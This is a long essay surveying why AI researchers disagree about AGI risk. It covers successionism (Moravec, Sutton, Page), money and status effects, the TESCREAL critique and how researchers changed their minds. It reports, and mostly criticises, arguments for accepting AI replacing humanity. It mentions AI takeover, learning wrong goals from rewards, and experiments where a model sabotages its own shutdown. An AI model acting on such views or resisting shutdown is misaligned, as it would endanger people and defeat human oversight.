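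An agreement to limit capability would also need a way to measure it. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's next-word predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is attractive because a lab can calculate it quickly and compare models with a single number.

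But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Labs also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This can make it much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity could therefore lead labs to rely more on rewards, which can teach a model the wrong goal.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both called publicly for the option to slow development, which is more cooperation than Tan's model allows for. But neither company has agreed to stop at any particular point. An agreement would also have to include Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs, and provide a way to detect cheating. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July letter, said that laws against collusion may also prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down. Governments could remove that obstacle, and might have to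 compel any company that refused to join.

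## Why do some researchers accept AI taking humanity's place?

Some AI researchers accept that AI may take humanity's place because they value intelligence or conscious experience and see no need for it to stay human. This view is called successionism. Some want a slow handover in which people live on in comfort, while others would accept human extinction.

Suppose two researchers both expect that by 2100 AI systems will make every important decision and people will live comfortably but have no say. One counts this as permanent disempowerment and puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 90%. The other thinks AI will make better use of the future than people would, and puts the chance at 1%. They agree about what will happen, so no experiment could settle their dispute. Such disputes are probably uncommon, since Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast guests they studied disagreed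 much more about facts than about values.

### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the best-known early version of this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he denied that this would be oblivion.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to match human reasoning in the 2030s and eventually do nearly all the work. Taxes on robot-run companies would pay for pensions, and governments would gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. People would stay in charge on Earth because only they could vote, and because engineers would build the law into the machines. Anyone could become a superintelligent machine, but would have to give up their legal status as a human and leave the planet. In space, these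 former humans and stray robot companies would redesign themselves without limit.

Moravec doubted that the retirement would last. In a 1995 Wired interview archived by Elon University, he described machine intelligence expanding through space towards Earth and said humanity probably wouldn't last long. But in another passage in the archive, he said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children does.

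In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky also wrote about mind children, which he imagined would think a million times faster than people. Minsky was one of the founders of AI research, so the idea had prominent support within the field long before AGI seemed close.

### De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, who built artificial brains, discussed the moral dilemmas of "artilects", or artificial intellects vastly more capable than people, in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). By 2008 he expected the question of whether to build them to divide humanity so bitterly that it would cause a war.

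In *The Artilect War*, De Garis describes three camps. "Cosmists" want to build artilects (artificial intellects). They think human concerns look pathetic in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and building a higher form of being gives them something like a religion. "Terrans" want to stop them, because artilects might come to see people as pests. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves by adding machinery to their brains. De Garis thought Terrans would reject this compromise, since a brain with enough added machinery would hardly differ from an artilect.

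De Garis predicted that the Terrans would strike first, before the machines became too powerful, and that the war would kill billions. The death toll is a weak forecast, because he got it by extending the trend from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars. But he also saw that people might kill one another over whether to build AI, even if the AI itself isn't hostile. He was torn between awe at what artilects could become and horror at the war he expected, but he kept building artificial brains.

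### Sutton's four stages of the universe

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is probably the most eminent researcher who defends AI succeeding humanity today. He shared the Turing Award announced in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided the history of the universe into four stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets produced life, and life is now producing designed beings. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers who understood a mind could deliberately improve it. Sutton therefore sees AI as a triumph of human self-understanding. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

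Sutton and Moravec disagree about human control of AI. Moravec had few qualms about keeping very intelligent machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because he thought engineers could make them enjoy it. Sutton argues that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* So someone who welcomes succession may still want strict safeguards, as Moravec did, or may object to them on moral grounds.

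### What Larry Page told Elon Musk

Elon Musk says that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. Accounts of their argument differ on when it happened.

Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, describes an argument between Musk and Larry Page at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk warned that AI might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter, since it would be the next stage of evolution and a machine's consciousness could be just as valuable as a person's. Musk replied that he was "pro-human". Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that the physicist Max Tegmark describes a similar argument, at a party in 2015, in his book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark recalled Page calling digital life "the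 natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

Musk gave a harsher version when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. He said that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). He also told the jury that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

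None of these accounts comes from Page. Musk and Tegmark both remember him defending digital minds, so he very probably did. The explicit remark about extinction is less certain because it comes from Musk, who was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission and had a reason to make that mission sound urgent.

### Does it matter what a mind is made of?

Successionists argue that a mind's worth depends on what it can think or feel, regardless of whether it runs on cells or silicon. Moravec thought engineers could probably replace every part of a person's body and brain with an artificial one while preserving the person. If he was right, people's value doesn't depend on their being made of flesh.

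Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He suggests that if AI could carry the flame much further and have better experiences than ours, we should let it.

But an AI successor could be better than people at science and strategy without having any experiences, and nobody has a reliable test for whether it has them. If machines without experiences replaced humanity, Faggella's flame would go out. Moravec's thought experiment doesn't remove this doubt, because it starts with a conscious person and preserves them, whereas companies train AI systems from scratch.

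Suppose a machine civilisation would contain ten times as much worthwhile experience as humanity if its machines were conscious, but there is only a 5% chance that they would be. Its expected value would be half of humanity's. Someone who thought conscious machines would have a million times as much worthwhile experience would favour replacement at the same odds. But even that person should prefer to wait if waiting would help people find out whether the machines are conscious, because extinction can't be undone.

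The argument for accepting replacement also requires more than machines and people having equal worth. If a machine's happiness matters as much as a person's, we have reason to treat the machine well, but killing the person is no more acceptable. The few safety researchers in Field's survey were the group most open to caring about AI welfare and also the most worried about catastrophe.

Some successionists value intelligence itself and think the more intelligent species deserves the future. By the same reasoning, more intelligent people would deserve more than everyone else, which few people would accept. David A. Price calls this kind of thinking a version of "might makes right" in a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

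Vox's reporter objects to judging value from a cosmic point of view. She writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us." This is a good answer to people who talk as if the universe had preferences. It is less effective against someone who expects AIs to be conscious, because things could then be valuable to those AIs too.

### Would AIs be humanity's children?

Like Moravec, Sutton compares AIs to children. He asked Price whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. He told Patel that people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified.

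Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Good parents try to raise their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning their whole lives, and Patel wants developers to do the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone agrees on. Patel doubted it, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

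The comparison also leaves out that children normally take over as their parents grow old, rather than by killing them. An AI that wiped out humanity would kill billions of people partway through their lives, many of them children. Those people have a claim to go on living, and a splendid future for somebody else wouldn't compensate them.

One researcher from a major AI company told a Vox reporter that it would be okay if humans didn't survive. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on because AI has learned from human writing.

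### Is replacement inevitable?

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is bound to happen:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

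He concludes that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries have agreed to ban chemical weapons without a world government, though superintelligence would be much more tempting to build. And the cleverest people rarely run countries, because power also depends on law, money and loyalty. A superintelligence might overcome those obstacles, but step four doesn't give enough reason to think it would.

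Even if succession is inevitable, it might not be good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make murder acceptable. Sutton agrees that the outcome could be good or bad. He is hopeful partly because he thinks the world's present state is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replied that a Russian under the tsar could have said the same and got the Bolshevik Revolution.

Nobody has asked humanity for its consent. De Garis's Terrans call the Cosmists supremely selfish for risking the lives of people who want no part in the project. Sutton told Patel that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or their own governments. That is true, but it's a poor reason to give them even less. Later in the conversation, Sutton said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and called this very important. If he means it strictly, he should oppose any takeover in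 the near future, because billions of people would refuse.

Faggella seems to know how unpopular the idea is. At his symposium in New York in September 2025, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

### Extinction or a gradual handover

People who accept succession are often describing very different futures:

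| Who | What would happen to people | Their attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Comfortable retirement on Earth while machines expand in space, though perhaps not for long | Welcomed it |
| Sutton | AI or enhanced humans take over | Wants it to be voluntary, but could accept extinction |
| Page, as Tegmark recalled | Digital minds develop without restraint | Thought it desirable |
| Page, as Musk testified | Extinction | Fine if AI survives |
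| De Garis's Cosmists | Possible extinction | Accept the risk |
| De Garis's Cyborgs | They become machines | Want it for themselves |
| AI company researcher quoted by Vox | Extinction | Okay with it |

Sutton accepts human extinction only conditionally. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said there was nothing sacred about human DNA. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

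A gradual handover is much easier to defend. People could live out their lives, and each generation could decide whether to give up more control. But at some point people could no longer take that control back, and their survival would depend on the machines' goals. In Moravec's version, the laws built into robot companies would gradually lose force in space, where no human voters could maintain them. Anyone who accepts a permanent handover therefore accepts some risk of extinction.

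### How common is the view?

Jasmine Sun, the journalist who interviewed lab researchers off the record, also heard successionist remarks in casual conversation. At a conference workshop, one man told her that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, but he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge. Another man, whom she describes as very influential, suggested that people without work might spend their time in virtual-reality headsets, happy but powerless. He said he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another 1,000 years from now than in what would happen to humans next year.

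Sun calls these views "successionist-lite" in the 80,000 Hours interview. She reports that neither man said he wanted people to die. She considers them niche and doesn't think they are common within the labs. The views worry her because it is hard to make AI policy with people who don't agree that humans should stay in control.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether such talk was just posturing. Sun said this was a fair question, but that even jokes can influence what people do. Her evidence was that young workers had taken jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in a permanent underclass. That is a financial motive, and she gave no example of someone acting on a belief in succession.

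Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, has a similar impression. He told Price that few people hold the belief, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Vox goes further, calling it "not a fringe view" and noting that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium. But people who attended don't necessarily share the view, as Carson showed, and some of the guests wanted to merge with AI rather than die out.

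Support for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible, is also a poor measure of support for AI taking humanity's place. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", but many people who like the movement may only want faster technology and less regulation.

No large survey of AI researchers appears to have included a question about whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. The AI Impacts survey could hide this view, because it gives human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A respondent who would welcome a world of flourishing AIs without people has no obvious way to say so.

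De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe us out. Usually between 40% and 60% said yes. But those votes are almost 20 years old, the voters had chosen to hear him speak, and he asked about accepting a risk of extinction, not extinction itself.

The share of researchers who hold the view is unknown. Even a small share could matter if it included people in charge of major AI projects. Page was running Google when it bought DeepMind in 2014, and Isaacson reports that Musk tried to stop the sale because he didn't want Page to control the future of AI.

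## Do profession, employer, money and status shape these views?

Researchers' views about AGI vary with their profession, employer and social circle, but it is hard to tell whether their jobs shaped their views or they chose jobs that suited views they already held. Money seems to affect what people do about the danger more than how large they say the danger is. Concern for status can make researchers more or less willing to call AGI dangerous, because an opinion that embarrasses someone among startup founders may earn them respect on a safety team.

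### Engineers and philosophers

In a 2021 study, Graham compared what technical and philosophical authors had written about the ethics of AGI, using discourse analysis, a close reading of texts for recurring arguments. In May 2019, Graham searched Engineering Village, a technical database, and PhilPapers, a philosophical one, for works on ethics that used terms such as "superintelligence". The search found 81 articles and books, of which 38 came from Engineering Village, 39 from PhilPapers and four from both. Graham labelled the passages about ethics and merged the labels into broader themes over several readings. Graham counted a theme as present in a work if the work contained at least a paragraph arguing for it.

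Both groups treated existential risk as the central issue, but they disagreed about who should govern AGI. Technical authors wanted to give technical experts more authority, because they thought the public would struggle to follow the issues and politicians would react to short-term fears. Philosophical authors preferred slower, more democratic decisions, and some doubted that anyone can be an expert on a machine that hasn't been built.

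Graham suggests that self-interest may explain part of the difference, since technical researchers can patent what they build and have more invested in its success. That is plausible, but published articles can't reveal their authors' motives.

The agreement about existential risk is weak evidence about the two professions, because someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to write about its ethics. The search therefore mostly found people who already took AGI seriously. The databases were also a rough guide to profession. Graham's examples of technical authors' doubts about democracy include a quotation from a paper co-written by Bostrom, a philosopher. Several of the quotations representing the philosophical side come from Yampolskiy, a computer scientist.

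Graham also cites an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, which suggests that philosophers fear advanced AI more than engineers do. The more theoretical group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 21%, while the more technical group put it at 7%. But these groups only roughly match philosophers and engineers, and the survey is about a decade old.

### What scientists find interesting

A researcher can neglect a danger without believing it is small. Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers, most of them senior, for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. About half worked on AI and the rest on biotechnology, which the study limited to making DNA to order and altering viruses to see how they spread.

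Many of the interviewees had what Nathan and Hyams call an "engineering mindset". They wanted to understand and build things, which left them with little curiosity about policy. One senior AI researcher said he would rather not have to think about governance, which he found "boring and distressing". Another said that people like him don't care much about applications because they want to know what thinking is.

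The interviewees often saw themselves as exceptions. They said their colleagues ignored the dangers, then gave detailed opinions of their own, frequently about a neighbouring field. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, or that the study may have attracted the few who do care. Either way, the interviews suggest that the people with most influence over a new technology pay little attention to its dangers, and that the people who worry about it work in neighbouring fields.

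Pay can have a similar effect. Several interviewees said that the best problem-solvers choose technical work over working on the politics because technical work pays best. One described people with technical skills and an interest in policy who left Washington for California, then went back to research because of the salaries.

These findings can suggest hypotheses about AI researchers, but they don't reliably describe AI researchers as a group. Only seven or eight of the interviewees worked on AI, most were in the United States, and Nathan and Hyams found some of them through their own contacts. They submitted the paper in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT made AI policy much harder for researchers to ignore.

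### Does money make people discount the danger?

If salaries and shares make people discount the danger, lab employees should be less worried than equally knowledgeable people elsewhere and become more worried after they leave. Surveys only weakly support this. Company researchers in the London survey were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much, and Field's industry participants were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. But the median estimate among industry researchers in the AI Impacts survey was at least 5%.

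The theory also doesn't easily explain why Hubinger and Marks warned publicly about extinction while Anthropic was paying them. Money could still have influenced them in a subtler way. An employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can justify staying in the job, without lowering that estimate, by believing that a rival company would do worse. Pay may therefore do more to make the race argument attractive than to lower anyone's p(doom).

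Shares in a lab appeal most to people who believe both that AI will soon transform the economy and that they will live to spend the money, because the shares will be worth most if both are true. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that independent writers and policy specialists in her community have joined labs partly because they want shares. She says people who do journalism or policy advocacy from inside a lab look like its lobbyists, so the public also loses an independent voice each time one of them joins.

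Developers also don't bear all the risks they create. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT asked 272 AI experts who is responsible for dealing with AI's risks and who is most vulnerable to them. According to MIT Sloan, the experts said AI developers, governments and regulators were mainly responsible, but users and other affected people were most vulnerable. Extinction is a partial exception because it would kill the developers too, but they are taking that risk in exchange for salaries and shares that most people will never receive.

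Giving up money to speak is good evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep such shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about AI's dangers, though at 75 he had less to lose than someone starting a career.

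These cases show that people can keep fearing AGI despite a strong financial reason to stop. They aren't evidence that most employees are hiding their fears, since people who leave quietly, or who stay because they see little danger, attract no attention.

### Is talk of extinction good publicity?

Some critics make the opposite accusation, that AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying or investing in. Warnings may also persuade governments to pass complicated safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

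The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argued in 2025 that talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful and encourages governments to treat AI as an arms race with China. It notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that could create $100 billion in profits. It also describes a 1980s American computing programme that failed to meet its goals after spending a billion dollars of public money amid fears that Japan would dominate AI.

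The programme shows that fear can raise money for AI that doesn't work. But AI Now's argument is mainly about the effects of talking about extinction, and a warning can help a company even if the person giving it is sincere. AI Now also described current models as shallow, which was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

People worried about the danger before companies had products to sell, which suggests that companies did not invent it for publicity. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, AI Impacts found a median estimate of 5% for the risk among researchers, most of whom had no AGI company to promote.

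If the danger is only a sales pitch, people without shares in AI companies should be unconcerned. The 272 experts in the Queensland and MIT study came from universities, governments and community groups as well as industry, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). They answered by the Delphi method, in which experts typically see the group's answers and can then revise their own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists among its main findings that many of AI's risks could have catastrophic outcomes. The study covered dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons as well as AI that pursues unintended goals, so it is evidence of concern about catastrophe in general, not extinction. Some of the experts may also depend on grants for studying AI risk, which would give them a different kind of stake.

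If the warnings about AGI were a publicity campaign, executives at the labs should warn more strongly in public than in private, but Coxon said they do the reverse. If the campaign was aimed at the general public, it has also gone badly. Sun says that when ordinary people hear a company's product might kill everyone, they wonder what the company is doing. She told 80,000 Hours that AI companies can no longer win the public over with advertising.

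Sun thinks the intended audience was different. For their first five years, she says, the labs were mainly trying to impress investors and recruit the best researchers, many of whom cared about safety. An executive who didn't care might therefore pretend to. She suspects that much of what Altman has said about safety was partly for this audience, and points out that Google promised DeepMind an ethics board when it bought the company. This explanation is more convincing than the idea of an advertising campaign, but it holds only if many researchers really are worried, because an executive gains nothing by faking a concern that recruits don't share.

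The accusation about regulation is harder to test. Rules that required every developer to buy an expensive licence would favour large companies. OpenAI and Anthropic now say that a general slowdown should be possible. It would cost the leading companies more than smaller rivals, because the leaders have the most to sell, but it could also stop those rivals from catching up. Either company could support a slowdown out of fear, self-interest or both.

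Sun's test for hype is to ask independent experts the same questions. If people inside and outside the companies share a worry, she says, it probably isn't just marketing. By that test, the fear of catastrophe isn't a marketing invention, though companies may still choose when to mention it and how dramatic to make it sound.

### How people sort themselves into jobs

Researchers at different employers could have very different views even if no job had changed anyone's mind. Some people go into safety work because they fear AGI, and people who think AGI is impossible rarely apply to a company that exists to build it.

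In this invented example, 1,000 graduates choose their jobs and nobody's opinion changes afterwards:

| | People | Put the risk at 50% | Put it at 5% | Put it at 0% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 7% |
| Join safety teams | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 37% |
| Build AI at frontier labs | 100 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 9% |
| Do other work | 830 | 40 | 300 | 490 | 4% |

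The safety teams end up about nine times as worried as the people who do other work. Most of the frightened graduates avoided jobs building AI at the labs, but the people who took those jobs are still more worried than those doing other work, because nearly everyone who saw no risk avoided them too. In this example, working at a lab doesn't frighten people and labs don't encourage frightening talk for publicity, though a survey of the three groups might suggest either.

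Sorting can also hide the influence of money. If pay made lab employees less worried, but the labs had recruited people who were more worried than average, the two effects might cancel out. To separate them, researchers would have to ask the same people for their estimates before they took a job and again a few years later. No published study appears to have done this for frontier labs.

### "Doomer"

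"Doomer", meaning someone who expects AI to end in disaster, has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, according to Qureshi's summary of the interview with Sun. Sun says it suggests a pessimist who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. She attributes much of the label's spread to the technology industry's political right, such as the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks. She says they have persuaded many American conservatives that anyone interested in AI safety also wants to censor social media.

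She thinks the insult matters because so few people can build frontier AI. If caution looks embarrassing, impressionable young people will go into other work. She sees the same attitude in startups that try to look daring by advertising something most people would disapprove of, which she calls "vice signalling". Mechanize says it wants to automate all human labour, and Cluely invites its customers to "cheat on everything".

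But Sun is mainly describing investors and startup founders. She says the "doomer" label carries less stigma at the frontier labs, where many doomers work. Technical safety research has high status there, partly because pioneers such as Hinton support it and partly because badly behaved models are hard to sell. The stigma is stronger in other professions. Journalists make fun of colleagues who believe in existential risk, she says, and her own editors nearly always ask whether a claim about what AI can do is just marketing.

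Status might therefore lead a founder, a lab researcher and a journalist to different opinions about the same evidence, or it might affect only what they say publicly. About a quarter of the July letter's early signatories stayed anonymous, but they may have feared their employers rather than embarrassment. Sun's account is based on conversations, and nobody has counted how many people have turned down safety work because of the label.

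### The culture of AI safety

People who fear AGI have their own community, with money and status to offer. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how this community maintains itself through career advice, online forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The community draws heavily on effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can using evidence and reason, and on longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is one of the most important considerations in ethics.

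Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a club to discuss the ethics of technology. The club reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and its members use forums where people debate AI's effect on humanity. The student decides to work on reducing the danger from AI, takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings. The student may notice only later that one community has influenced all these decisions.

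Money has strengthened this community too. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through a fund connected to his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt later that year, but many of the organisations and projects it had chosen to fund had already expanded the community's influence. A safety researcher whose grant depends on the danger being serious also has a financial interest, though usually a much smaller one than a lab employee with shares.

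If Ahmed and colleagues are right, agreement within the community is weaker evidence than it looks. The 59 safety leaders whose median estimate was 25% in 2026 may not have formed their estimates independently. If most of them learned the subject from the same few books and forums, an error in those sources could have misled them all.

Doctors also learn from the same textbooks, but their agreement is still useful because they can see whether patients recover. Safety researchers have less feedback of that kind, since nobody can observe how often AGI causes extinction. They also disagree a great deal for people who supposedly share a culture. Belrose puts the chance of AI takeover at 1%, while others put it much higher. Ahmed and colleagues didn't examine rival communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more insular than mainstream machine learning or AI ethics.

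Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, researchers who feared existential risk avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. That independence may have let them study AGI when it was still unfashionable, but it may also have left them with fewer critics who didn't already share their assumptions.

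### The ideologies behind AGI

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the wish to build AGI and the fear of it to the same set of beliefs. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, followers of these movements hope to improve humans with technology, expect superhuman intelligence, want to settle space, try to reason better and do good more effectively, or care a great deal about the distant future.

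*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that the ideals behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism and other discriminatory attitudes from eugenics remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that this has led to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also say that developers use words like "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

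In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres applies the theory to extinction. Torres agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but rejects Bostrom's broader definition of existential risk, which also covers the loss of humanity's potential. For some longtermists, fulfilling that potential means filling the universe with vast numbers of happy digital people. Torres doesn't think it would be a tragedy if those people never existed, and fears that trying to create them would harm many people alive now.

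Torres once found the arguments for extinction somewhat convincing but now objects that nobody has explained how AGI could kill everyone. Torres says the reply that a superintelligence would invent methods beyond our understanding is an appeal to magic, and that with magic anything could happen. The objection is fair for some of the stranger scenarios, such as tiny machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. It is less fair in general, because a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. But chess has fixed rules that guarantee one player can win, and nobody knows whether intelligence alone would give an AI such a decisive advantage over humanity.

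In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share unspoken premises, including that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan denies that the seven movements form a single ideology. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance human beings or settle space. Brennan compares the shared premises to those of Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech but disagree about almost everything else.

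Brennan also answers the charge that people who fear AGI would sacrifice the living for a tiny chance of a distant paradise. Most people who fear AGI expect dangerous AI within decades, so they think it threatens people alive today. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone in 30 years will worry about it whether or not they care about digital people. On this view, Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts.

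The TESCREAL theory may help explain why so many people in Silicon Valley took AGI seriously before most academics did. It can't explain why they disagree about the danger, because it attributes the same ideology to both sides, including Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. It also explains less about the concern of researchers such as Hinton and Bengio, which Torres regrets but doesn't trace to a lifelong commitment to any of the seven movements.

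### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that it is too simple to expect the people who know a technology best to trust it most. MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, found that the people who produced the technical knowledge were often less sure of it than those who only relied on it. The designers knew about the awkward measurements and doubtful assumptions, while those one step away saw only the finished results. People further away, such as supporters of bombers who saw missiles as a rival weapon, were also very uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology therefore dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name.

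Some evidence about AI fits this pattern. Sun found that many people at frontier labs fear disaster, while startup founders and investors, who are one step removed from the labs, use "doomer" as an insult. The public is further removed still, and is about three times as likely as researchers to say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

Other evidence doesn't fit the trough. Hinton and LeCun both helped invent the technology, so distance can't explain their disagreement. Superforecasters are further from AI than the specialists in their tournament, but were less worried about extinction. The scientists whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed were often more critical of neighbouring fields than of their own. One had worked with the safety rules for making DNA and was amazed that protein designers had nothing similar, whereas the trough predicts more trust from someone one step away.

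People can be both afraid of AI and certain about the outcome. Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%, is more certain than someone who says 40%. MacKenzie's idea is about how sure people are that a technology works as its makers say, and someone can be terrified of AI because they are sure it works. To test the idea, a survey would have to measure both how confident people are in their estimates and how closely they work with frontier models. The published results of the main surveys of AI researchers don't compare the two.

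Even if the people closest to AI have more doubts, they may not be better at predicting its effects. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

### Does the cause of a belief matter?

You can't tell whether a belief is true just from knowing why someone holds it. A rival builder might pay an engineer to report that a bridge is unsafe, and the bridge might still collapse. Rejecting the warning only because of the payment is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Similarly, even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the wish to build AGI came from, we can't infer from that history whether an AI would resist being switched off.

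The cause of a belief can change how much weight it deserves as evidence. A lab employee's warning about AGI can count for more than a reassurance because the warning goes against the employee's interests. Suppose an employee with valuable shares would call AGI safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous, and would otherwise call it dangerous. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should become only slightly more confident that AGI is safe after hearing the employee say so, moving from 50% to about 53%. If the employee instead calls AGI dangerous, the probability of danger should rise from 50% to about 67%, because the employee is twice as likely to say this if AGI is dangerous (20%) as if it is safe (10%).

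The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher whose friends and funders all expect catastrophe. An outsider learns little from that researcher's fear, but would learn more if the researcher said the danger was smaller than their community believes.

Anyone who can judge an argument doesn't need to know who pays the person making it, so discounting testimony in this way is useful mainly to people who can't. If an experiment shows that a model sabotages its own shutdown, other researchers can repeat the experiment, whether the person who ran it owns shares in Anthropic or is funded by people who fear AGI.

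## What has changed researchers' minds?

The best-known researchers who changed their minds about AGI revised their beliefs about AI, but what they wanted for humanity stayed mostly the same. Yudkowsky stopped trying to build superintelligence quickly after he worked out a new idea about goals. Hinton and Bengio became afraid when language models turned out much better than they had expected. Organised debate has changed researchers' views far less.

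These cases help show what drives opinion, because people who change their minds keep the same training and much the same values. But they aren't a fair sample. The press is more likely to cover a pioneer who becomes afraid of AI than a colleague who stops worrying. People also explain their change of mind afterwards, when they may remember their reasons as neater than they were.

### Yudkowsky's mistake about goals

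Yudkowsky wrote the online message *Sites* (1996) when he was 17. It announced a web page that offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The singularity is the point when minds smarter than ours begin to change the world in ways we can't predict.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructs the argument he believed in 1997:

1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning.
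2. If it has none, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can't count against any plan.
3. If it has one, people have failed to agree on it for thousands of years, so finding it probably takes a superintelligence.
4. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do.

The second step is reasonable, because if every option is worth the same, there is no reason to choose one over another. The mistake was to assume that any mind that worked out what was right would be compelled to do it, an assumption Yudkowsky says he didn't notice. Without it, a superintelligence could discover the meaning of life and still pursue something else. He also felt he had to hurry, partly because he feared that weapons based on nanotechnology would arrive first.

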